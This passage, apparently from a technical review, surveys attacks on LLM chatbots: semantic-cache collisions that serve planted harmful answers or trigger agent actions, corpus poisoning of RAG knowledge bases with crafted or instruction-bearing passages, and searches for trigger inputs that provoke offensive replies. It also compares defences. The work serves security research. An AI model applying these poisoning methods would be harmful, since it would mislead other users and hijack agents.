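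A shared cache also lets one user affect another. An attacker can send a message that leads the model to write a harmful answer and whose embedding is close to that of a common question. The cache may then return the harmful answer to anyone who later asks that question. In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone asks whether they can give their child aspirin and reads that a low dose is safe. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, not access to the cache's storage.

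*Similarity Is Not Validity* points out that a cache returns the stored answer directly, whereas the language model in a RAG system may not use a bad passage. Some caches also store software agents' actions, so a false match can trigger an action instead of just displaying a wrong sentence.

### Locality against collision resistance

In January 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues argued in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that the weakness follows from the purpose of the cache. They compared its keys with the output of a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns any text into a short code. Hash functions also have collisions, because there are more possible texts than codes, but the *avalanche effect* makes them hard to find. Changing a single bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of 50%, so an attacker can't use a near miss to get closer to a collision.

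A semantic cache needs the opposite property, *locality*, meaning that similar queries get similar keys. If the insurer's cache used a cryptographic hash, adding a question mark to "Does travel insurance cover skiing" would produce an unrelated code, and the second customer would have to wait for a new answer. With embeddings, small edits usually produce small changes in the score. This lets the cache recognise rewordings, but it also lets a program gradually edit a message towards a match with a chosen question.

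The argument shows convincingly that a similarity-based key can't have the avalanche effect, but not that every useful cache must be open to collisions. It doesn't rule out an ideal key, which would be the same for all questions with the same answer and different for all others. Current embeddings are far from this ideal, as the nearly identical scores for "increase my credit limit" and "reduce my credit limit" suggest.

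Zhang and colleagues add a formula for the share of matches that are wrong:

Pr(wrong | match) ≥ 1 − Pr(right) / h.

Here h is the hit rate, the share of incoming messages for which the cache returns a given stored answer, and Pr(right) is the share for which that answer would be right. Suppose an answer is right for 10% of messages and the cache returns it for 15%. Out of 1,000 messages, 150 get the answer, but it can be right for at most 100 of them, so at least 50 of the 150 matches, or a third, are false.

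Correct matches can't outnumber the messages for which the answer is right, so the cache wrongly returns the answer for at least h − Pr(right) of all messages. Dividing by h gives the formula. If the answer is right for 10% of messages but the cache returns it for only 8%, the formula gives 1 − 10/8, or −0.25, which doesn't constrain the error rate. All 8% could be correct matches, or none of them.

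The bound also doesn't measure vulnerability to attacks. It doesn't model embeddings or an attacker, and it would hold equally for a cache that returned answers at random. It describes averages over all traffic, but an attacker cares about one question. A cache could have almost no false matches overall and still give a planted answer to everyone who asks about aspirin.

Error budgets similarly don't limit how many of the wrong answers affect one question. A 1% budget allows a cache such as Cui and colleagues' Surplus to give 1,000 wrong answers to 100,000 queries, and all of them could go to people asking the same question.

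### The collision experiment

Zhang and colleagues found experimental evidence that attackers can exploit the weakness. They drew 50 harmless questions at random from Natural Questions and tried to make each one match an entry created by an unrelated, malicious message. They used GPTCache with a threshold of 0.8 and did not assume that the attacker knew the cache's embedding model or threshold.

The two versions of the attack made the harmless question match the planted entry in 86.9% and 83.1% of cases. The person asking received a harmful answer slightly less often, in 81.1% and 77.1% of cases, because the language model had sometimes refused the malicious request. On the commercial services, the hit rates were 78% to 81% for AWS Bedrock and 87% to 88% for Azure. Hit rates varied little across five language models, from 81.0% to 84.6%, as expected, because the match happens before the harmless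 question reaches any language model.

The attack works on an undisclosed embedding model because collisions often *transfer*, meaning a text crafted for one model also works on another. The table shows how often this happened with four small models.

| Model used by the cache | Message crafted with MiniLM | Message crafted with GTE | Message crafted with E5 | Message crafted with BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
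| MiniLM | 93% | 80% | 56% | 51% |
| GTE | 79% | 92% | 60% | 56% |
| E5 | 54% | 58% | 94% | 87% |
| BGE | 50% | 53% | 82% | 93% |

Between different models, the transfer rate ranges from about 50% to 87%. Collisions transfer well between MiniLM and GTE, and between E5 and BGE. The main experiment on the test cache used messages crafted with BGE against a cache that used E5, so other combinations would probably have given lower hit rates. All four models are much smaller than the embedding models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that some developers now use, and the table doesn't show how well collisions transfer to those.

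Fifty questions is a small sample. If each question counted once, a measured rate of 86% would be compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 93%, so the difference between AWS and Azure could be chance. But other teams have found similar rates. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with 500 samples in *LaCache* and got matches in about 80% of the cases where the language model had written the harmful answer. Wu and colleagues used a different method that keeps the crafted message close to the target question. With 500 attempts for each condition, it succeeded 82% of the time on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba.

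The threshold of 0.8 was lenient for the E5 model. *Similarity Is Not Validity*, by some of the same researchers, reports that when real chat prompts were replayed through a cache using this model, 84% of the matches were wrong even at 0.90, without any attacker. A company that calibrated its threshold on its own traffic would probably have chosen a higher one. Zhang and colleagues report that hit rates fell gradually as they raised the threshold to 0.90. In Wu and colleagues' tests, success stayed stable up to 0.95 and then dropped sharply, but thresholds that high also block many useful matches.

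In the collision experiment, the victim asked the attacker's exact target question, but real customers would word it in their own way. Wu and colleagues tested 20 rewordings of each of 20 target questions, and between 70% and 96% of the rewordings also received the planted answer. If the cache already holds a genuine answer to a nearly identical question, that entry may score higher than the planted one, and the attack became less successful as the other cached queries grew more similar to the target. Entries also expire, by default after 10 seconds on Alibaba's service.

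Most importantly, the attack requires the attacker and the victim to share a cache. The experiments on commercial services show that their matching rule is vulnerable, but not how many companies let strangers share cache entries. A company avoids this problem if it gives each customer a separate cache or if its chatbot returns only staff-written answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that reuse stored tool calls. The hit rate was 90.6%, and the agent's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. Taken literally, the paper defines accuracy as the share of results that matched the attacker's goal, but then 3.2% would mean that the attack almost always failed. Given the high hit rate, accuracy is more likely to be the share of tasks that the agent still completed correctly. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and a planted entry made the agent sell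 the user's shares.

### Secret salts and separate caches

Websites protect stored passwords by adding a secret or random string, called a *salt*, before hashing them. A cache can similarly add secret text to every query before computing its embedding, so that an attacker who doesn't know the salt can't compute the final keys. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of adding a five-token salt, and the best one lowered the hit rate by 21 percentage points, which would reduce a rate of 83% to about 62%.

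Salting works much better for passwords than for embeddings because adding a salt to a password changes its whole code unpredictably (the avalanche effect). Small additions change an embedding only slightly, so texts that were close without the salt tend to stay close with it. In a bag-of-words system, the salt can even create false matches. "I need a kidney" and "I need a loan" share three of their four words and score 0.75. With the same five secret words added to both, they share eight of nine and score 0.89, which is above the toy bot's threshold.

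A company that adds a salt should therefore set a new threshold. *Similarity Is Not Validity* compared several defences on the E5 model, each adjusted to wrongly reject about 5% of harmless matches. The table shows the share of planted entries that each defence blocked. In the second and third types of attack, the crafted message contains a rewording of the target question and material that steers the answer. Messages of the third type are about as long as ordinary questions and read more naturally.

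| Defence | Collisions with unrelated text | Wu and colleagues' attack | More natural wording | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | none |
| Secret salt | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% | none |
| Comparison with a new answer (LaCache) | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion check | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

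In the first column, a well-chosen threshold alone stopped nearly all the collisions with unrelated text, so the high hit rates in the original experiment seem to be largely due to lenient settings. An attacker who aimed for the stricter threshold might do better. Messages that really do resemble the target question are a more lasting problem, because neither a salt nor a stricter threshold can reliably reject them.

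Filters that inspect only the incoming message also do poorly on such attacks. Wu and colleagues tested one that looks for unusual text (average F1 score 0.37), one that rewords each message (0.53), and a group of classifiers trained to recognise malicious instructions (0.50). A crafted message may look reasonable, and the harm appears only when the cache returns that message's answer to someone who asked something else.

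Giving each user a separate cache prevents the cross-user attack, whatever the message looks like, but the system can no longer reuse one user's answer for another. If 200 customers each ask the same question once, a system with a shared cache calls the language model once and reuses the answer 199 times, while one with separate caches calls it 200 times and stores 200 copies.

A compromise is to share only answers that staff have reviewed and keep newly generated ones separate. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* describes a system that could make this more efficient. When a new query narrowly misses a reviewed answer, a language model checks in the background whether the answer would fit. If it would, the system links the new wording to that answer for later users. This increased the proportion of reused answers that had been reviewed, but not the total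 hit rate.

### Checking a match before reusing the answer

Another approach uses similarity only to find a candidate, then uses a second check to decide whether to reuse it. Liang and colleagues check the answer, because an attacker can freely choose the words of a message but has much less control over what the model writes back. When a query matches a stored one, a small language model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if its beginning is similar enough to those tokens.

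In their own tests, the check reduced the collision attack's hit rate from about 80% to at most 1%. The cache still reused answers for 85% to 93% of harmless rewordings, compared with 95% to 100% without it. They estimate that a cache with the check keeps 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an unprotected cache. They also prove that the check catches attacks with high probability if the harmful answer differs clearly in meaning from the genuine one and the difference appears in the first tokens. An attack designed around these conditions still succeeded in 17% of attempts.

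The same check did much worse in the comparison above, blocking fewer than 40% of the entries in the second and third columns. Many of those attacks plant a short wrong fact, such as a false date. Two answers that differ only in a year can have nearly the same embedding, so a check that compares answer embeddings can miss wrong numbers and names.

The deletion check in *Similarity Is Not Validity* returns to the text of the stored query. It removes parts of that text and looks for the largest gain in similarity to the new query:

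gain = max cos(s, q) − cos(k, q),

where q is the new query, k the stored one, and s a shortened version of k. If the stored query is just a rewording, removing words usually makes it less similar. If it contains something extra, removing the extra part makes it more similar.

Removing polite phrases can also raise the similarity. If the stored query is "Please tell me does travel insurance cover skiing" and a customer asks "Does travel insurance cover skiing", the bag-of-words similarity is 0.79, and it rises to 1 when the first three words of the stored query are removed. A second test therefore checks whether the removed words influenced the stored answer, for example by appearing in it. "Please tell me" did not influence the answer, so the customer receives it.

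Together, the two tests reduced the share of attempts that ended with a harmful answer from 30.0% to 0.6% for the attack with the most natural wording. This comparison probably favours the defence somewhat, because the same researchers created the attack. The defence blocked a smaller share of entries with the other three embedding models, between 70.5% and 79.8%, and only 65% on another set of questions. When the attacker knew the victim's exact wording and optimised against the defence, 8.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 58.7% without the defence.

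Another way to limit the influence of a single entry is to match against groups of questions. Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby compare each new query with the centre of a cluster of related questions, which lowered the success rate of their attacks from 52.77% to 14.27% (*Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems*, 2026). The attacks used small wording changes that alter a question's meaning, so the result is better evidence about similarly worded questions with different meanings than about unrelated text that matches a stored question.

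Some newer designs check the conditions under which a stored answer is valid. In *Beyond Query Similarity*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) extract conditions from the stored answer, such as who it is about and what the user may access, and compare them with the new request. Depending on the result, the system reuses the answer, sends it to a verifier or generates a new one. Averaging the mismatches could hide a serious conflict, since three perfect matches and one contradiction give an average mismatch of only 0.25. A separate rule therefore blocks direct reuse whenever the system finds an explicit contradiction.

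This approach may suit narrow domains best, because developers can list the details that matter. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for business data that applies fixed, domain-specific checks after the similarity search and generates a new answer if any check fails. In a test with 200 ordinary queries, the cache reused 47 of the 54 answers it should have reused and made no false matches. Because the test included only 146 queries that should not have matched, the true false-match rate could still be as high as about 2%. The checks added about 20 milliseconds, while each reused answer saved about three seconds.

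Any check on the stored query also depends on what the cache uses as its key. Some caches use only the last message of a conversation, so "And for my wife?" perfectly matches the same words from another customer, even if one customer was asking about travel insurance and the other about a bank card. Including the whole conversation in the key lets the cache distinguish the two questions, but it also results in fewer matches.

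## Passages planted in the knowledge base

Many companies build part of their chatbot's knowledge base from text that their staff did not write, such as public web pages, customer reviews, support tickets and documents shared with partners. Someone who can add text to one of these sources can attempt corpus poisoning by planting passages that the search will retrieve for other people's questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a knowledge base copied from Wikipedia, where an attacker only has to edit the right pages before they are copied. The attacker may want to make the chatbot give a particular wrong answer or refuse to answer, or to fill its search results with junk.

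### One passage for many questions

A planted passage can reach many customers if its embedding is close to those of many questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, define the attacker's goal as finding the passage that maximises

(1/n) × Σ (qᵢ · a),

where q₁ to qₙ are the embeddings of n sample questions and a is the embedding of the passage. The average of these dot products equals q̄ · a, where q̄ is the average of the question embeddings. The attacker therefore has just one target, the centre of a group of questions. Questions about cancelling insurance lie close together, so a passage aimed at their centre may rank high for all of them, including wordings the attacker never saw. If the sample questions are varied, the attacker can sort them into groups and build one passage for each.

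Many retrievers rank passages by dot product instead of cosine similarity, which gives the attacker another advantage. The dot product grows with the length of the vector, so a passage can score high even if its direction matches the question's poorly. Suppose a question has the embedding (1, 0) and the passage that answers it has (0.9, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.9, but a planted passage at (3, 4) scores 3 and ranks first. The planted passage also ranks first for a question at (0, 1), scoring 4 against 0.9 for the correct passage at (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity ignores length, so the correct passages rank first both times, with 0.99 against 0.6 for the first question and 0.99 against 0.8 for the second.

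### Attacks on older and newer retrievers

Zhong and colleagues' program starts with an ordinary passage and repeatedly replaces single tokens to raise the passage's average similarity to a set of sample questions. It requires full access to the retriever's parameters. The researchers measure success by the share of new questions for which at least one planted passage reaches the top 20 results.

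When one planted passage of 50 tokens was added to a collection of 2.7 million, the retriever Contriever returned it for 84.2% of the queries in Natural Questions. Retrievers trained on labelled questions were harder to attack. Fifty planted passages succeeded for 18.8% of queries with one version of DPR and 34.3% with ANCE. But 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, succeeded for at least half of the queries with every single-vector model tested.

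The passages also worked on subjects they were not built for. Fifty passages built with Natural Questions reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions about finance. Most of the text was gibberish, but it could include a readable message. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a conspiracy theory about the government, ten passages were still retrieved for 59.6% of queries.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed these results, with one exception. For a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, the original paper reported a success rate of 0.5% with a single passage. The team measured 48.4% and suspected a typo in the original. They also cut the time needed to build a passage from four hours to 15 minutes by optimizing it toward the average question embedding instead of comparing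 it with each question.

When they attacked Contriever on a collection of arguments, the planted passages had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At five times the usual length, a passage needs only a fifth of the cosine similarity to get the same score. With a newer retriever, Dragon+, planted passages averaged 70.87 and ordinary ones 65.65, so the planted passages gained little from length, and this attack had minimal effect.

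*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes a *continuous-space attack*, which alters embeddings directly instead of replacing one token at a time. It modifies the embeddings of an existing passage's tokens so that the words change but the embedding of the whole passage stays nearly the same. A second model then turns the new token embeddings back into text. The retriever treats the result much like the original passage, but a reader learns nothing useful from it. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters but no sample questions.

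The method was less successful at reaching the top of the results, but its text was harder to detect. For Natural Questions, the researchers imitated the first result for each query, and their passages reached the top 10 in 49.0% of cases, compared with 77.3% for token replacement. However, the text had an average *perplexity* of 231, compared with about 8,000. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text:

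perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each of the n tokens. Gibberish has a high perplexity, so a filter can catch it easily.

Most newer retrievers resist token replacement much better than Contriever. Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison of eight retrievers planted 50 passages in collections of millions of passages. The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

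| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

These results assume that the attacker has full access to the model, so they are close to a worst case for this method. Li and colleagues attribute Contriever's weakness largely to its use of the dot product. Vector length can't fully explain the results, though, since BGE-M3 and Linq also did badly on HotpotQA. Crowded embeddings may contribute. Among the seven models other than Contriever, those with a higher average similarity between passages were much easier to attack on MS MARCO (a correlation of 0.91), but this pattern was not clear in the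 other two collections.

GTE's developers have not published the details of its training, so nobody else knows why it did so well. Its 0% also comes from testing only one kind of attack. Token replacement relies on estimates of which change will help, so a better search might find passages it missed.

### Why these passages rarely work on another model

Planted passages hardly transfer between retrievers, unlike the messages in the cache experiments, which were crafted for one small embedding model and matched on another 50% to 87% of the time. Li and colleagues tested the passages built for each of eight retrievers on the other seven, and the success rate was always below 1%, even with Contriever as the target. Zhong and colleagues had found rates below 0.5% between Contriever and a further-trained version of it, so passages don't necessarily transfer even between closely related models.

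No experiment has compared the two attacks directly, so any explanation is conjecture. One likely reason is that a cache collision is easier to achieve. The crafted message has to pass a fixed threshold for one chosen question, and 0.8 was a lenient threshold for at least one of the models. A planted passage has to outrank almost everything in a collection of millions, for questions the attacker hasn't seen. A roughly correct embedding may therefore be good enough for the cache but not for the search.

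The kind of text probably also affects how well an attack transfers between models. The 2025 reproduction suggests that token replacement may depend too heavily on one model's parameters, and that token embeddings may differ too much between models for the result to carry over. The more natural text from the continuous-space attack transferred better than token replacement on most of the datasets tested. Passages that kept 70% of an original document's words, with the rest replaced at random, transferred best. This fits the idea that different models represent meaningful text much more similarly than gibberish.

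A company therefore can't rely on keeping its choice of retriever secret. An attacker could train an imitation of the retriever and write passages that target the imitation, though Li and colleagues did not test this. It would be easier to write a passage that any good retriever would score as relevant.

### From being retrieved to changing the answer

In a RAG system, a planted passage has two hurdles to clear. The chance that it changes the answer is

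P(retrieved) × P(the model adopts the claim, given that it was retrieved).

A gibberish passage may be retrieved but fail to produce the attacker's chosen answer because it makes no claim. According to *TRIS* (2026), each passage planted in PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025, has one part that gets it retrieved and another that supports the wrong answer. If the attacker has no access to the retriever, the first part repeats the target question. Five passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

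An attacker who copies the expected question into a planted passage doesn't need to tailor the passage to a particular retriever, because nearly every retriever scores a copy of the question highly. For example, a fake review on an insurer's website could repeat "How do I cancel my policy?" and then give a false phone number. However, each passage works only for one question and its close variants, and the attacker has to know or guess that question.

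Zhang and colleagues repeated PoisonedRAG and 12 other attacks in one benchmark. On Natural Questions, the search retrieved PoisonedRAG's passages with an F1 score of 0.96, but only 62% of the answers changed to the attacker's choice. Giving the attacker full access to the retriever raised this only to 64%, probably because retrieval was already nearly perfect. The success rate was 81% on HotpotQA and 91% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

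Later attacks concentrate on the second hurdle. CorruptRAG needs only one passage per question and presents the false answer as a correction, with phrases such as "the latest data confirms". Its two versions succeeded for 88% and 89% of Natural Questions queries in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Passages that contain instructions to the model succeeded more often, at up to 97%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) describes two other attacks that use fluent false passages. AuthChain adds dates and signs of authority, while the Purpose attack words its claim as an update that doesn't contradict the older text.

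*ToxicRAG* (2026) also limits the attacker to one document per question and treats retrieval and adoption as separate requirements. Its retrieval measure counts a hit when the search returns any planted document, even one made for a different question, so a high hit rate would not prove that the search returned the document made for that question.

Most of the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark became less effective when the knowledge base contained more correct material. When the researchers added more passages containing the right answers, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. The better version of CorruptRAG fell less, from 88% to 50% and from 99% to 47%. The extra passages displace planted ones from the search results and give the model more evidence for the right answer. The attacks were also less effective in conversations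 of several turns and in systems that decide for each question whether to search.

### What a small collection changes

These experiments used public test collections, most of them far larger than a company's knowledge base. The most relevant test is probably the reproduction team's attack that used no sample questions and instead targeted the centres of groups of passages. The team tried it on collections of 8,674 arguments and 57,638 financial texts. With Contriever, the attack succeeded for more than 80% of queries when the number of planted passages was 0.01% of the collection's size (about one passage for the arguments and six for the financial texts). DPR and Dragon+ were again hard to attack.

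An attacker can more easily guess what customers will ask when a chatbot covers a narrow subject. Almost every insurer gets questions about cancelling a policy or reporting an accident, so PoisonedRAG's assumption that the attacker knows the question is quite realistic for an insurer's chatbot. The attacker can also check whether a planted passage worked by asking the chatbot that question.

The right answer is also likely to appear in only one passage, unlike in the expanded collections. If a chatbot gives its generator five passages, five planted ones that rank above the right passage will push it out. Adding several correct passages in different words should help, but staff then have to update all of them whenever a rule changes, and any they miss will leave false information in the knowledge base.

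A small knowledge base is easier to protect because people can read it. If it has 500 passages and ten change each week, one employee can check every change. If all the text comes from staff, as in many older chatbots, a customer can't plant a passage without access to a staff account.

### Limiting vector length and filtering suspicious passages

A company that uses a dot-product retriever can limit the length of its passage vectors. Zhong and colleagues tested this by shortening every vector longer than a maximum α:

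a′ = a × min(|a|, α) / |a|.

The formula printed in their paper has this fraction upside down, which would make long vectors even longer. With α = 1.75, the attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. Ordinary search accuracy, measured on the top 20 results, fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Switching to cosine similarity reduced the success rate to 0% but lowered accuracy to 49.8%, probably because Contriever's developers trained it to use the dot product. The test appears to have used passages built without the limit, so an attacker who expected the limit might do better.

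Keyword search also stopped this kind of attack. None of the passages built for Contriever, or for BM25 itself, reached the top 20 with BM25. This supports the earlier point that hybrid search gives some protection against gibberish but little against a copied question.

Perplexity filters also catch only some planted passages. GPT-2 perplexity separated Zhong and colleagues' gibberish from ordinary passages almost perfectly. But when Kumar and Sahaym used GPT-2 to screen the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions, it missed every one, because a language model had written them in fluent English. In a test on Quora questions, passages from the continuous-space attack were also hard to tell from ordinary ones by perplexity.

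Other filters look for duplicates, unusual embeddings, or groups of suspiciously similar passages. Kumar and Sahaym ran seven existing filters on four collections and measured how many legitimate passages each one removed. They timed the filters on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

| Check | What it looks for | Honest passages removed | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Unlikely text | 0.3% | 503 ms |
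| Duplicate check | Copies and near copies | 3.9% | 0.4 ms |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| RAGuard | Uneven text or unusual similarity to the query | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| DRS | Unusual embeddings | 10.3% | 0.4 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar passages | 24.4% | 125 ms |
| Contradiction check | Passages that disagree | 42.0% | 7,258 ms |

Losing legitimate passages is especially harmful for a chatbot that covers a narrow subject. If the first stage of TrustRAG is equally likely to remove any legitimate passage, it will remove the only passage with the right answer about one time in four. A duplicate check can't catch an attack that uses a single passage, and it may remove legitimate pages about similar products.

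Published detection rates may also be too high because many tests use planted passages that are unusually easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the search still retrieved 93% of the passages, but the share missed by their re-implementation of RAGuard rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. In another test, they lengthened planted medical passages with shuffled words to match the length of the genuine ones, and the share missed by the first stage of TrustRAG rose from 0% to 82.7%.

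Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used passages containing the target question, and 12 did not report how many legitimate passages the filter removed at the threshold used. Kumar and Sahaym re-created several of the attacks and defences, so their exact figures may not carry over to the original systems. But Zhang and colleagues also found that detection had a negligible effect on most attacks. Defences that combined detection with changes to the prompt or the system did better but only partly stopped the attacks.

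A detector can miss planted passages because of its threshold, even when its scores still distinguish them fairly well. After the same padding, Kumar and Sahaym's scorer rated a planted passage as more suspicious than a legitimate one about 95% of the time. At its original threshold, however, it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. A new threshold that removed 5% of legitimate passages reduced the miss rate to 32.1%, but a company would need examples of the attack to know that it should change the threshold.

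Training the retriever on planted passages has helped only a little so far. In the paper that introduced the continuous-space attack, using 7,000 of these passages as wrong examples reduced the attack's success by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, without harming ordinary search.

### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach limits the influence of planted passages that reach the language model. RobustRAG, which Kumar and Sahaym list among the existing defences, has the model answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only the answer generated from it. This makes it possible to *certify* the combined answer, which means proving that no set of planted passages up to a certain size could change it.

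A simplified version that counts votes shows how such a proof works. Suppose that the right answer gets n₁ votes from honest passages and the most popular wrong answer gets n₂. In the worst case, m planted passages push out m passages that supported the right answer, and all vote for the same wrong one. The right answer still wins if

n₁ − m > n₂ + m, or n₁ − n₂ > 2m.

If seven of ten passages say that customers have 30 days to cancel, two say 14 days and one doesn't mention it, the right answer, 30 days, leads by five votes. Any two planted passages could at most narrow the vote to 5 to 4, but three could reverse the result.

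The proof gives no guarantee for a chatbot with only one passage that contains the answer, because the lead is then at most one vote and a single planted passage can replace that passage and win the vote. PoisonedRAG's five passages would also defeat the method in the ten-passage example if they all reached the search results. The method needs a separate model call for each passage and can struggle with questions whose answer combines facts from several passages.

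### Controlling who can write

For a small company, controlling what enters the knowledge base is probably more useful than detecting false passages later. Staff can approve changes before the chatbot uses them, and the system can keep reviews and tickets out of the collection it uses for questions about prices or rules. If the company records each passage's *provenance* (who added it, when, and from which source), it can remove everything from a source that turns out to be compromised. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites D-RAG as an example of a system built around provenance controls.

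The experiments described here give no success rates for these measures, which would depend heavily on how well staff protect their accounts and check changes. Provenance also doesn't show whether a passage is true. Kumar and Sahaym did not test fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources, and none of the defences they surveyed has a defined feedback process for adjusting its trust in a source. If an employee pastes a false claim from a customer's ticket into an official help page, the record will show a trusted author, and only someone who knows the correct rule will notice the mistake.

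## What the generator does with missing or wrong evidence

A chatbot with a threshold switch gives its generator only the messages that the search could not match. In the earlier example with 1,000 messages, the bot rejected 105 at the middle threshold. If it passes these to a fallback generator instead of declining to answer, 57% of the messages the generator receives are out of scope, compared with 10% of all messages. The telemarketing bot's generator also gets no material from the search.

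Unusual wording does more damage when the generator has to answer without evidence. When Perçin and colleagues made language models answer from memory, typos lowered their scores sharply, while models given the correct passages mostly recovered. Good general knowledge didn't predict good use of evidence. The Mistral model they tested was the best of three when it had the right passages, although its results from memory varied from one question set to another.

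### Why early generators kept giving the same reply

Early neural generators were trained to give a high probability to the replies that people had written. This favours vague replies, because they fit many messages and their wording hardly varies. Suppose 5% of people answer a question about early repayment with "I don't know", while the other 95% give helpful replies in 40 different wordings, none more common than 3%. A program that picks the most probable reply will send "I don't know".

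He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, measured how often a generator sent its most common reply. After training on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, one reply accounted for 37.4% of the generator's output, compared with 10.0% for the most common human reply. With film subtitles, the shares were 20% for the generator and 0.47% for people. In technical support conversations about Ubuntu, they were only 4.4% and 1.1%.

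### Replies that change for the wrong reasons

A good generator should give much the same reply when a customer rephrases a message, and a different one when the customer reverses its meaning. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for both behaviors on Ubuntu conversations. Their F1 score, from 0 to 100, compares the technical actions in the generated reply, such as "install" or "download", with those in the original human reply. Rewording a message should not change the score, but adding "not" should lower it because the original reply no longer fits.

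The table gives the results for VHRED, a recurrent generator that scored 5.94 on unchanged conversations. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the averaged word embeddings of the model's replies before and after each change.

| Change to the conversation | Should the reply change? | Score, ordinary training | Score, trained on such changes | Similarity of the two replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
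| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 | 6.47 | 0.71 |
| Common small words removed | No | 5.49 | 6.23 | 0.50 |
| Single words and phrases paraphrased | No | 5.38 | 6.39 | 0.58 |
| Whole utterances paraphrased | No | 4.25 | 5.89 | 0.40 |
| Grammar errors added | No | 5.60 | 5.93 | 0.58 |
| Negation added | Yes | 6.06 | 5.01 | 0.69 |
| A word replaced by its opposite | Yes | 5.85 | 5.43 | 0.66 |

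Paraphrasing whole utterances lowered the score by more than a quarter, while negation and opposites made no statistically significant difference. Although negation reverses the meaning, it changed the replies only about as much as swapping neighbouring words did, with a similarity of 0.69 to the original replies.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. A score of 5.94 means the model seldom mentioned the right action in the first place, which leaves little room for negation to lower the score. Part of the loss from paraphrasing may come from the paraphrasing program, which sometimes dropped information. Human judges rated its output 3.26 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

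To teach the model to react to negation, Niu and Bansal added a penalty to its training:

penalty = max(0, M + log P(r | x′) − log P(r | x)),

where r is the human reply, x the original conversation and x′ the negated one. With their margin M of 0.1, the penalty disappears once the reply is about 10.5% more probable after the original than after the negated version. This lowered the score on negated conversations to 5.01 and left ordinary performance intact. In a comparison of 100 replies, however, human judges preferred the ordinary model's reply 41 times and the retrained model's 34 times, with 25 ties. Training on all the harmless changes together worked better. It raised the ordinary score to 6.74, and judges preferred those replies 49 to 28.

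Another of their experiments shows that measuring how often bots complete a task can hide their failure to use language. Two bots, each with a private list, exchanged messages and proposed entries to find the one entry on both lists. They succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced every word in the messages with random ones, the bots still succeeded 82% of the time by proposing entries. When the researchers kept the original names and randomized only the other words, the bots succeeded 95% of the time, so they gained nothing from those other words.

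### Searching for messages that produce an offensive reply

In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay soon after release because it had posted racist, sexist and obscene messages. *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020) recounts that people had tried a variety of inputs to provoke it. Researchers then asked whether a program could find such inputs automatically, even for a generator trained on polite conversations.

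He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, listed offensive replies and used a program to find inputs that could produce them. With full access to the generator's parameters, the program adjusted an input until the generator gave the chosen reply a high probability. They call a successful input a *trigger input*. Generators that always chose the most probable next word produced very few of the listed replies. The risk arose mainly with *sampling*, in which the generator draws each word at random according to its probability. Chatbot developers used sampling to make replies more varied.

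With sampling, the search found trigger inputs for about 10% of the offensive replies. In the 2019 experiments, the rate for a generator trained on Ubuntu conversations was 16.4%, or 7.8% when the input also had to resemble something a person might type. One fairly natural message about being unable to buy some software could lead to the reply "you have no money".

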